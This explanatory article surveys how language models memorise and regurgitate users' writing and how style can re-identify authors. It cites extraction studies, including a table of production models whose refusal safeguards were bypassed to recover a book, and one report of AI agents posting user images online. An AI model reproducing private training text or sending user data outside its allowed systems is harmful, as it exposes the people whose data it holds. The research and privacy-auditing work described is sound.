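# Memorisation and Authorship Attribution: Privacy Risks When Users' Writing Trains Generative Models

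## Two ways a user's writing can be exposed

A generative language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Much of the training text comes from ordinary people, including their forum posts, comments and conversations with chatbots. Some organisations also use a model to write synthetic text, an artificial collection that resembles a real one, so that they can share it without sharing the originals.

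A model trained on users' writing can expose them in two ways. It may memorise part of what a user wrote, retaining that text beyond what general patterns in the data would let it produce, and may then repeat it in its output. Researchers call word-for-word repetition regurgitation. The output may also keep enough of a user's style for a reader to identify them, even if it repeats none of their text. Authorship attribution is picking the most likely writer from a set of candidates, and authorship verification is deciding whether two texts share a writer. Both rely on stylometry, the measurement of habits such as word choice, punctuation and sentence length. Either kind of exposure can lead to re-identification, in which unnamed text is linked to the person who wrote it, but the two need different tests and remedies.

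### How users' writing reaches a model

Developers first train a model on text gathered mainly from the public web, a stage called pretraining. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four sources that may contain personal data: the public internet, datasets licensed from other businesses, material from users and paid crowd workers, and chats that users allow the company to use. Microsoft uses web crawls and standard research datasets for its Copilot assistant, and excludes paywalled sites and sites that have opted out by the industry's usual methods.

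Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts and on people's exchanges with its AI features. In April 2025 the company announced that from 27 May it would include European users' public posts and comments unless they opted out, but not private WhatsApp conversations (Fortune, 2025). On X, one setting controls whether Grok, the site's chatbot, trains on a user's posts and their chats with it. According to AARP, an American organisation for older people, a user can untick the setting or make the account private, which also keeps the posts out of Grok's training.

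Developers use chat logs at later stages, when they try to make an existing model more helpful. The remaining route is fine-tuning, in which somebody, not necessarily an AI company, trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised collection. A hospital might use patient records, or a forum operator might use ten years of posts. Meta reports that its own training data contains trillions of tokens (words or parts of words), so one person's writing is a tiny fraction of it, but the same person may account for a noticeable share of a forum's archive.

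### What the chatbot providers do with conversations

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford study, compared the privacy policies of six US frontier developers. All six appeared to train on their users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The companies' own pages from 2026 mostly match this for consumer accounts, but business customers have different terms.

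OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that it trains ChatGPT on individuals' conversations unless they opt out, and that an opt-out applies to new conversations. It does not train on Temporary Chats or, by default, on data from business accounts or its API, the service through which other programs call the model.

Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, revised in October 2026, Google may use chats to improve its models when a setting called Keep activity is on, and human reviewers read some of them. Google keeps the reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their history. With the setting off, or in a temporary chat, Google holds the conversation for 72 hours and does not train on it. However, the user's settings do not control Google's processing of chats "to create anonymised data to improve Google services", and whether a text counts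 as anonymous depends on what one thinks can identify its writer.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes training on consumer chats as something the user chooses to allow, while Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* describes the same arrangement as training by default unless the user opts out. Whatever the user chooses, Anthropic may also use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train the models its safety team works with. Anthropic does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude. Users who allow training also accept a retention period of five years instead of 30 days, a change Anthropic announced in 2025.

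Microsoft trains on consumer Copilot conversations unless the user opts out. It excludes people who have not signed in, people under 18, organisational accounts, and everyone in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam.

Under several of these policies, opting out does not undo training that has already happened. Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* states that a user's data stays in finished models and in training runs already under way. Several policies also allow a click on the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button to override the opt-out. OpenAI may then train on the whole conversation attached to the feedback, and at Google, feedback can bring in the last 24 hours of chats.

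The safeguards the companies describe apply mainly to identifiers. Microsoft says it removes names, phone numbers, postal and email addresses and similar details before training. Anthropic detaches chats from the user's ID and filters or obscures sensitive data. OpenAI says only that it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training sets. Even if all these measures worked perfectly, they could leave a person's spelling, punctuation and favourite phrases unchanged. Outsiders also have no good way to check how well the measures work. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told ABC News in *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026) that there was "very little transparency" about what companies remove.

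### Three ways of making synthetic text

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that wants outside researchers to study how its treatments turn out, but does not want to hand over patient records. It could release synthetic records instead. If the hospital only needed dummy records to test a computer system, it could describe the format to a model without showing it any patient records. But for research, the synthetic records must preserve the real relationships between treatments and outcomes, and the signals that make the data useful are often the ones that make it sensitive.

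So the generator has to see the real texts somehow, and there are three usual ways.

In the first, the organisation fine-tunes a model on the private collection and then samples from it. Sampling means that the model writes a new text by repeatedly picking the next word at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. The model is not given any real post while it writes, so anything that leaks has passed through its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A sampled text need not correspond to any one original, since thousands of writers have shaped the same weights.

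The second way involves no training. The organisation puts a few real posts into the prompt as examples and asks the model for more of the same kind. Because the original posts are in the model's context when it generates text, it can copy phrases from them directly into its output.

The third is to have the model reword every record individually while keeping its meaning. This tends to preserve the most detail. It also preserves the structure of the collection, with one output for each original and, if the organisation keeps each account's records together, one set of outputs for each person. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) warn in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification* that each rewritten post may reveal little about its writer when read alone, while all the posts from an account still show the same habits repeatedly.

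Copying from a prompt is not strictly memorisation, because the text was never part of the model's training. The distinction helps an engineer find the fault but makes no difference to the person whose writing is exposed. A check of the released text will find the copied passage in either case.

### One post, four outcomes

An invented example makes the two risks easier to separate. A gardening forum plans to publish a synthetic version of its archive. One member, Dana, once posted this:

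> Leeks gone to rust again, whole row. honestly?? gutted. Got spare netting if anyone near the Mill Road plots wants it, ring 01632 960417 – not after 9 tho, little one's asleep

Dana has recognisable writing habits. She doubles her question marks, drops the capital after a full stop when she is annoyed, writes "tho", and often adds a dash and an afterthought.

Suppose the synthetic archive contains the text "Slugs had the lot. Got spare netting if anyone near the Mill Road plots wants it, ring 01632 960417 – not after 9 tho". This text is both copied and recognisable. Most long copied passages will also be recognisable, because a person's exact words reflect that person's style.

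Now suppose it contains: "Surplus netting available near the allotments. Please telephone 01632 960417 before 9 p.m." The phone number is copied, but Dana's writing style is not. Nobody could tell from the prose that Dana wrote it, but anyone can call the number without knowing that.

A third possibility is "greenhouse door's blown off again. honestly?? fuming. neighbour reckons he'll fix it thursday – not holding my breath tho". This has a different subject from the original post and shares no two consecutive words with it, so a search for copied passages would find nothing. But someone who knows Dana from another forum, or who has software and many of her old posts, may well recognise her.

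The archive may also contain a passage such as "Rust is common on leeks in a wet autumn. Wider spacing helps." This passage is not copied, and it is not recognisable as one member's writing because any number of members could have supplied it.

Some cases are harder to classify, such as the sentence "A grower by the Mill Road plots, who has a small child, lost her leeks to rust and is giving away netting." It shares no long run of words with Dana's post and has none of her writing habits, yet anyone who knows the allotments could guess whom it describes. Amin and colleagues call this semantic reconstruction, in which the synthetic data preserves the meaning of a record and few other records in the source have the same meaning. It belongs with copying because it exposes the post's content.

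The opposite mistake is to see copying where there was none. A model that has learned that local phone numbers begin with 01632 will sometimes generate a number that happens to belong to a member whose posts were not in its training data. Amin and colleagues call such a match a phantom disclosure, meaning one that would have occurred without that person's data. They find these often enough that simply counting matches overstates the leak.

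| What leaks | What the attacker must already hold | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A phone number, address or other identifier | Nothing beyond the output | Deleting or replacing identifiers before generation, and checking the output for any that remain |
| A distinctive copied passage | The original, or a search engine that can find it; nothing at all if the passage is revealing in itself | Discarding or rewording output that matches the source |
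| A recognisable style | Other writing by the candidates | Changing the writer's habits across everything released from that writer |

The remedies in the table are not interchangeable. If the forum deletes Dana's number and has a model reword her sentences, it may well stop the copying, but her style can still come through because, as Ma and colleagues note, a paraphrase may preserve it. That risk depends heavily on how many of her posts the forum releases. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment by Bao and Carpuat with Reddit comments. When the attacker had one comment to work from, the true author was among the eight best guesses 2% of the time. With 16 comments, the figure was 93%. Because the comments were unmodified, these figures measure the risk before any protection, not the risk from a synthetic archive. Still, they are a good reason to test a person's released texts together rather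 than one by one.

Conversely, a generator could reproduce Dana's phone number even if it turned every post into prose so uniform that no stylometric test could identify the author.

Deleting identifiers has its own weakness, because the surrounding text may let someone infer what was removed. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers recovered masked details by retrieving related documents and inferring what was missing. If the forum blanks out "Mill Road" but leaves in the name of the pub opposite, a reader could still work out the street.

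Two related problems need different tests. The first is the guessing of traits such as age or income from what somebody writes, which *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes from memorisation. The second is leaks through web trackers. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) found that trackers on nine of 42 chatbot sites sent users' exact prompts to third parties. Training data can also escape without any model reproducing it, in which case checking a model's output for copying or style would not detect the leak. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which images that users had put into ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites after its AI agents sent data out of internal training and testing systems (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*).

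### Who might be looking

What an attacker can do depends on what the attacker can reach.

Somebody who can query the model can type the first half of a post and see whether the model produces the second half, and can do so thousands of times with small changes. If they can also see the model's probabilities, they can check whether a certain text is unusually easy for the model to predict. Anyone with a chatbot account has some of this access, and anyone who downloads a model's weights has all of it. Microsoft tells users that its models learn general relationships in language and do not memorise specific conversations, and that it tests and filters for reproduced training data. The first claim fairly describes the aim of training but is not a guarantee, since generative models do sometimes expose their training data, as Amin and colleagues point out.

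An attacker who sees only the released text has a harder job, because they cannot query the generator and must work with whatever was sampled. This is usual with synthetic collections, since organisations often publish the texts and keep the generator private. An identifier in the text is still as useful to this attacker as to anyone else.

The third attacker also holds other writing by the candidates, such as old blog posts, posts from a public account under a real name, or work emails, which makes writing style a privacy risk. The reference texts can be of a different kind from the released ones. Ma and colleagues test their system against an attacker who has journalists' news articles and tries to identify the same journalists behind synthetic tweets. An attacker without any outside writing can still compare two batches of released posts and decide that the same person is behind both.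 This does not reveal a name, but it links writing the person may have wanted to keep separate, and one identifying detail in either batch then identifies the person behind both.

An organisation that checks its own data before release is better placed than all three, because it has the originals and can keep some real records from the same source away from the generator. These held-out records serve as a control, since any match between them and the synthetic text cannot come from memorising them.

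### The measures

Three of the recurring measures in this field describe texts, while the others describe how well an attack works or the best it could possibly do.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. For example, "Not after 9" is a word 3-gram. Long word n-grams that appear in both the source and the output suggest copying. Counts of short character n-grams, such as Dana's "??", help describe a writing style.

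Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model assigns probability p<sub>i</sub> to each of N words, given the words before it, the perplexity is

exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p<sub>i</sub> ).

A model that gives every word in a text a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20 on that text. Unusually low perplexity on one person's post, compared with similar posts from elsewhere, is a hint that the post was in the model's training data.

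An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, with similar texts placed close together. The kind of similarity it captures depends on how it was trained. Amin and colleagues use an embedding of 768 numbers to compare meanings, whereas Ma and colleagues use embeddings that respond to style. In a style embedding, a complaint about leeks and a complaint about a greenhouse door could be close together if they were written in a similar style.

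Many attacks try to sort records into members, which were in the training data, and non-members, which were not. The AUC is the chance that such an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Because the AUC is an average, it can hide a small group of people who are badly exposed. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members an attack correctly identifies when it may wrongly flag only, say, one non-member in a thousand. For example, an attack on 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members might identify 2% of the members at that setting and guess at random about everyone else. Its AUC would be about 0.51, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, but 200 of the 210 people it flagged would be members.

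The last measure, ε (epsilon), comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about a procedure that uses private data. Under this guarantee, one record, or one person's data, can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e<sup>ε</sup>. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so the procedure behaves almost as it would without that data. At ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. At ε = 10 it is about 22,000, which makes the guarantee very weak, although the procedure may protect people better in practice than this limit guarantees.

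The guarantee also limits the attack in the previous example, because an attack's true-positive rate can be at most e<sup>ε</sup> times its false-positive rate. An auditor can therefore use an attack's results to estimate a minimum value for ε. If an attack reaches a 2% true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the ratio is 20, so unless that ratio is due to sampling error, ε must be at least the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. If the designers had promised ε = 1, there must then be an error in their proof or their code.

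## How models come to reproduce a user's text

### Why training stores some passages

During training, a model's error on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, and the loss is the total of these errors. After each batch of text, the training program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it.

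A model can lower its loss on most text by learning general patterns. After training on thousands of gardening posts, it can give "rust" a fair probability after "leeks gone to" even if Dana's post was not among them. It may also have learned that six digits follow 01632 in a phone number, but general patterns don't indicate which six are in Dana's, so each digit gets a probability of about one in ten. The loss on the six digits is then 6 × ln 10, or about 13.8, and only learning these exact digits in this context will lower it much. If training raised each digit's probability to 0.9, the loss would fall to about 0.6, and the model would complete the number correctly about half the time when given the words before it.

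Training on a post once rarely changes a model's weights enough for it to reproduce the post word for word. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted chosen sequences into the continued training of existing models and found that verbatim memorisation required a non-trivial amount of repetition. Between repetitions, the model trains on other text, which can undo the changes to its weights.

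The timing of a text's appearance in training affects memorisation for the same reason. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with one and eight billion parameters on data into which they had inserted book passages, biographies and chat logs between one and 256 times. When they inserted the texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model had not memorised them. When they inserted them only during the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the texts were spread throughout training. Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so posts in a fine-tuning set are at greater risk of being memorised.

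### What counts as memorised

Researchers define memorisation by a model's behaviour because they can't read a passage directly from its weights. The same passage can count as memorised under one definition but not under another.

Under the broadest definition of memorisation, a passage is extractable if some prompt makes the model produce it. Early work counted memorisation this way. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) verified about 600 sequences from OpenAI's GPT-2, while *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) recovered over 30 million distinct 50-token sequences from GPT-Neo 6B by generating far more text. The count depends heavily on how long the search runs, so finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model memorised nothing. The definition also needs an exception for prompts that already contain the passage, since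 any capable model can repeat text from its prompt.

AI developers more often report discoverable extraction, a test for somebody who holds the training text. The tester takes a passage, usually of 100 tokens, gives the model the first half and checks whether it continues with the second. The model normally uses greedy decoding, which means taking the likeliest token at every step, so there is only one possible continuation. A passage z passes if

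greedy(z<sub>1</sub> … z<sub>50</sub>) = z<sub>51</sub> … z<sub>100</sub>.

But chatbots usually sample, and a user can ask more than once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore work with p<sub>z</sub>, the probability that a single sample reproduces the ending exactly. It is the product of the probabilities of the ending's tokens. A passage is (n, p)-discoverable if the chance of seeing the ending at least once in n samples is at least p:

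1 − (1 − p<sub>z</sub>)<sup>n</sup> ≥ p.

If p<sub>z</sub> is 0.001, the chance of seeing the passage at least once in 1,000 samples is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. Reaching 90% takes 2,302 samples.

Greedy decoding can overstate or understate how likely a model is to reproduce a text. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in an ending has a probability of 0.87. Greedy decoding reproduces the ending every time, but sampling produces it only about once in a thousand attempts, because 0.87<sup>50</sup> is about 0.001. Hayes and colleagues found the opposite with a passage they tested on Pythia 12B, a research model. Greedy decoding matched the original for 36 tokens, then diverged because the true next token was only the second most likely. Sampling produced the full ending 16.2% of the time.

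Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in its training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them, and unlimited sampling raised the figure to 9.04%. With only a few attempts per email, however, sampling would extract less than greedy decoding. To check whether the matches were due to chance, they ran the same procedure on 10,000 emails from a different collection that the model had not seen. Even after 500,000 attempts per email, only 0.3% of these had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails.

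Counterfactual memorisation asks what difference a record made. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines it as

mem(x) = E[M(x) | x in the training data] − E[M(x) | x not in the training data],

where M(x) is a model's accuracy on the record x, and E is the average over many models trained on random parts of the collection. According to *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, the experiments took 400 models, and the records with the highest scores were generally unconventional texts, such as passages in capitals, tables, lists and multilingual text.

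Counterfactual memorisation and the extraction tests can give opposite results. A software licence that appears in thousands of documents is easy to extract, but its counterfactual score is close to zero because removing one copy changes almost nothing. An odd post that appears once may have a high score because the model could not have learned its contents from any other text, yet the model may never reproduce it in full. The counterfactual score is closer to what a user wants to know, which is how including their post affected the model. But measuring it requires training hundreds of models, which is expensive, and the original experiments used models far smaller than current ones.

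Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) give the newest definition in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. As a control, they measure how likely the model is to produce comparable text that it cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training ended. They use those probabilities to set a threshold τ that such text rarely or never exceeds. A passage is extractably memorised only if p<sub>z</sub>, the model's probability of producing it, is above τ and somebody could almost certainly obtain it within a realistic number of queries. A passage that meets only the first condition is memorised but not practically extractable.

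All the extraction definitions are based on output that matches the original wording, exactly or closely. But a model may correctly answer a question about a passage it cannot recite. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that word-for-word memorisation does not necessarily predict what a model will reveal in response to ordinary questions.

### What raises the risk

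*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that the extraction rate rises with the size of the model, the number of copies of a text in the training data and the length of the prompt. Later work has mostly confirmed this. Each relationship is log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in one of these factors adds roughly the same amount to the extraction rate.

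Duplication in the training data strongly affects whether a model reproduces a text. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested models whose complete training data is public, so they could search it for copies. When they supplied the beginning of a randomly chosen training document, the models produced the true continuation only 1.0–2.2% of the time, and mostly for documents that had duplicates.

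How strongly a model memorises a text depends on the number of copies relative to the rest of the training data. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies left a weaker trace in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion. A forum post is therefore at more risk of being reproduced by a model trained on the forum's own small dataset than by a general model, if the two are otherwise alike.

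Near-copies of a text also help a model memorise it. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted artificial 100-token sequences into 100 books and fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They then tested how well an attack could tell the inserted sequences from similar ones they had left out. With ten exact copies of a sequence, the AUC was 0.90. When they changed four tokens in each of the other nine copies, it was still 0.87, and with 32 tokens changed it was 0.68. A single copy gave 0.59. So overlapping fragments of different texts reinforce one another, and counting only exact duplicates misses some of the repetition. In The Pile, a widely used training collection, almost 30% of the duplicated sequences also had at least one near-duplicate with at most four tokens changed.

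Larger models memorise more on average. Greedy decoding extracted 0.76% of the Enron emails from Pythia 1B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, memorisation also became measurable with fewer copies in the larger model.

A longer prompt helps an attacker because it narrows down which text the model should continue, so the attacker's knowledge matters as much as the model. Wei and colleagues inserted biographies into the training data, listing details such as a person's birthplace, university and email address. When a biography appeared 16 times, an attacker who knew every detail but one could almost always infer the missing one from the eight-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. An attacker who knew only the person's name did much worse.

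Fine-tuning often takes several passes through a small collection, so the model sees every post several times. Ten passes are not quite the same as ten copies in one pass, but both give the model ten chances to learn the same text. The best evidence on personal details in this setting is hard to interpret. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models for 10 to 25 passes, depending on the dataset, one of which held 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. They then gave each model the words that came before a patient's or doctor's name, plus the name's first letter.

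With greedy decoding, a small Llama model completed the correct name 25 times before fine-tuning and 91 times after, but it found only 15 distinct names in each case. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model made 83 correct completions before fine-tuning and 48 after. Under a looser count, which accepted any name from anywhere in the dataset, the small model scored 11,754 after fine-tuning. It had already scored 9,638 before training on these private records, presumably because many of the names are common. Without that baseline, a tester would have attributed nearly all of the matches to fine-tuning.

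In the same hospital data, the number of times a name occurred explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model reproduced it. Szep and colleagues suggest that context and usefulness for the task matter more. Their results may understate the risk from a generator of synthetic posts, because they studied names that appeared only in the model's input, not in the text it learned to write. A generator of synthetic posts normally learns to predict every token of every post, including any phone numbers.

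A clean test result can also become out of date when the model is trained again. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) describes email addresses that testers could not extract from one version of a model but could extract after it had trained on more data of a similar kind. Retraining a model without some people's addresses could also expose the addresses of others.

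### Books in open and deployed models

Much of the strongest recent evidence comes from books, because copyright lawsuits have made them important and their text is easy to check. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models whose weights anyone can download on 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, gave the model 50 tokens at each step and calculated the probability that it would produce the book's next 50 tokens.

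Memorisation varied enormously between books. Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model, had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen sequences from the collection that contains these books, but passages it had at least a 1% chance of reproducing covered 91% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers could regenerate almost the whole book from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel, coverage was 0.38%. Even at a more lenient threshold of 0.1%, most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage. As a control, Cooper and colleagues tested books published after the model's training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in them came close to the 0.1% threshold.

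Commercial services add safeguards, such as training a model to refuse and filtering its output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such systems in August and September 2025. In one run on each, they measured how much of the same Harry Potter book they could recover in long, nearly exact stretches.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Safeguards bypassed? |
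|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

These figures show what was possible but are not typical. Ahmed and colleagues mainly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, and most of their runs recovered 10% of a book or less. They also used different settings for each model, so the table cannot be used to rank the models. Still, it shows that a deployed system can hold far more of a text than its ordinary answers reveal, and that refusing to reproduce the text does not remove it from the weights.

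Much of what a model has memorised, even from a famous book, cannot practically be extracted. Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded the control threshold for Llama 3.1 70B, but only 12.3% could be extracted word for word within 100,000 queries per passage. A passage at the threshold would take about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to produce.

### Text the model never saw

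A match between a model's output and somebody's writing does not prove that the model memorised the writing. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports cases in which a model completed a passage word for word although its training data did not contain that exact passage.

Part of the explanation is that removing the exact text leaves near-duplicates in the training data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which tried to replicate one of these experiments, found that many of the memorised documents were licences and other boilerplate. A model trained without any copy of a licence dated 2013 can still complete it from the copies dated 2012 and 2014. Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that such near-duplicates should count as training text, and that the earlier work therefore treated some text as unseen when the model had in effect seen it.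 Their argument is fair for licences and famous quotations, but it doesn't explain much about short strings, which a model can often predict without having seen anything close to them.

Cooper and colleagues tested how often OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data is public, could correctly complete Wikipedia text from its training data, compared with entries written after training. Using greedy decoding, the model completed 7.54% of 10-token endings from the training data and 1.84% from the later entries. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training data.

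A match between a model's output and a user's text is good evidence of memorisation when the passage is long, but weaker evidence when it is short. The details that can hurt people most, such as phone numbers and email addresses, are only a few tokens long, so a model may well produce a matching string without having memorised it.

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested whether models reproduce email addresses and phone numbers from their training data in 32 languages. They gave three multilingual models the text that preceded each detail in the training data. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Most successes came when the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as the person's name or a fax number that differed from the phone number by a digit or two. When they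 kept only prompts that shared little text with the answer, the success rate fell to nearly zero in every language.

Luo and colleagues' results are good evidence that some earlier studies mistook guessing for memorisation, but they do not show that models cannot memorise personal details. The models had at most 13 billion weights and learned from a huge web collection in which most individuals' details were probably rare, and the study did not test fine-tuning. Its filter also discards any address that resembles its owner's name, even if the model had memorised it. Wei and colleagues got almost perfect recovery when they inserted biographies 16 times and gave the attacker most of the text. The two results are compatible if models usually lose a detail that appears once in a vast collection but retain one that appears many times.

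### From famous books to one person's post

A Harry Potter book is a poor comparison for Dana's post. People quote, review and reprint famous books, so a web collection contains many copies of their best-known passages, whereas her post may exist in only one place. Her post is also only about 30 words long, which is too short for the standard test that uses a 50-token prompt and a 50-token continuation.

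Fame seems to matter mainly because famous texts are copied more often. Wei and colleagues inserted passages from popular and unpopular books equally often and found no noticeable difference in how well their smaller model memorised them, and only a slight one in the larger. Obscurity therefore gives a post little protection if it appears often enough. But for a post that occurs only once in a large pretraining set, the 1.0–2.2% that Barmina and colleagues found for randomly chosen documents is a better guide than the Harry Potter results. Even that is probably too high, because most of their successes were duplicated documents, and it applies only to an attacker who already has the document's true beginning.

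How often a model reproduces its training data also depends on the prompt. When Barmina and colleagues prompted their models with ordinary sentences that were not in the training data, between 0.4% and 2.8% of the outputs contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from that data. The range was 9.0% to 13.6% when the prompts were the beginnings of texts in the training data. With no prompt, it was 1.9% to 41.4%, depending on the model and the collection.

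Unprompted generation is the closest case to synthetic data, because an organisation may let a fine-tuned generator write thousands of posts without prompts. Most of the long matches were licences, code and templates, which expose nobody. But 6.6% of the unprompted outputs from one model, Comma, contained a long run of text that occurred only once in its training data. Some of these runs may have had near-duplicates that an exact search would miss, but an organisation still cannot assume that a generator will copy only boilerplate. The models were pretrained but had no chatbot training, so these rates may not hold for chatbots.

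A user's text can appear much more often in fine-tuning data than in pretraining data. Suppose the gardening forum fine-tunes a model on its archive of 10 million tokens for ten passes. Dana's post then appears once in every 10 million training tokens. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, 16 copies among 100 billion tokens amounted to one appearance in about 6 billion. Dana's post would appear about 600 times as often, but the model would not be 600 times as likely to reproduce it, because fine-tuning often uses smaller updates and may adjust only a small part of the model.

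Shilov and colleagues made the closest measurement, using a fine-tuning set of 8.7 million tokens. After one pass, a sequence that appeared once could be detected only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.59, while one that appeared ten times had an AUC of 0.90. This suggests that a single post is hard to detect after one pass but could be much easier to detect after ten passes. However, detecting that a text was in the training data is easier than making the model reproduce it, so the AUC does not measure how often the model would reproduce the text.

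A user's writing is also repeated in ways a book's text is not. Dana may offer the same netting every spring with the same phone number, and other members may quote her whole post when they reply. If she signs every message with a line about her allotment, the archive could contain hundreds of copies of it. A forum that counts each post as one record would miss this repetition, which may make her phone number some of the text a model is most likely to reproduce.

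## How a writer is identified from style

To recognise Dana by habits such as "tho" and doubled question marks, someone normally has to compare a text with other writing known to be hers. Researchers have been refining this method since the 1960s, and the newest language models can sometimes name an author without any samples of their known writing.

### From word counts to language models

Modern stylometry began with the Federalist papers, American political essays from the 1780s, some of which could have been written by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison. The statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace could not use sentence length to tell them apart, because Hamilton and Madison averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words per sentence. According to Time, the statisticians instead counted 30 words, many of them function words, the small grammatical words such as "by", "of" and "also"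 that turn up in any essay. In his known writings, Hamilton used "upon" three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison. Words like "war" and "executive" depend on an essay's subject, and Mosteller told The Harvard Crimson that they were no use for telling the men apart.

A single writing habit is weak evidence of who wrote a text. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) estimates that a person's preference for "since" or "because" typically gives less than one bit of information, and one bit only halves the number of plausible authors. Identifying a writer from style works by combining many such preferences.

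Counting character n-grams also captures habits that nobody thought to list. With runs of four characters, the program counts "tho" followed by a space separately from "thou", which distinguishes Dana, who writes "tho", from somebody who writes "though". The counts also include "leek", which reflects her subject, vegetables, rather than her style.

With thousands of counts, some must matter more than others. A common scheme multiplies a word's frequency in a text by log(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. This favours odd spellings and pet phrases, but it also favours topic words and gives no weight to a function word that appears in every text. Stylometrists therefore often rescale each count by how much it usually varies between texts. A linear classifier then learns a weight w for each feature j and each candidate a, and gives a text with feature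 values x the score

s<sub>a</sub> = b<sub>a</sub> + Σ w<sub>aj</sub> x<sub>j</sub>,

where b<sub>a</sub> is a constant for that candidate. The highest score wins.

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can learn its own features if researchers fine-tune it on texts labelled by author. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) did this with news articles, emails, blogs and Reddit posts. Each collection had between 50 and 150 candidates, and the true author was among the classifier's five best guesses for 80% to 96% of texts. But such a classifier covers only the authors in its training set, so adding a candidate means training it again.

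Style embedding models can compare writers who were not in their training data, so they don't need retraining for new writers. They learn to place texts by the same person close together and texts by different people far apart. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested six of these models on pairs of Amazon reviews of about 700 words. They measured cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. With the best model, the average distance was 0.20 between reviews by the same person and 0.37 between reviews by different people, and the AUC was 0.96. The threshold that best separated the two groups was about 0.26, although some pairs fell on the wrong side of it.

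Language models offer a further method that needs no training on labelled authors. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, first have a model rewrite every text in a neutral style. They then show a model one of the candidate's texts beside its neutral version, followed by the neutral version of the anonymous text, and calculate how probable the real anonymous text is as the next thing to come. If t is the anonymous text, c the candidate's text and N(·) the neutral rewriting, the score is

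log P[ t | N(t); c, N(c) ].

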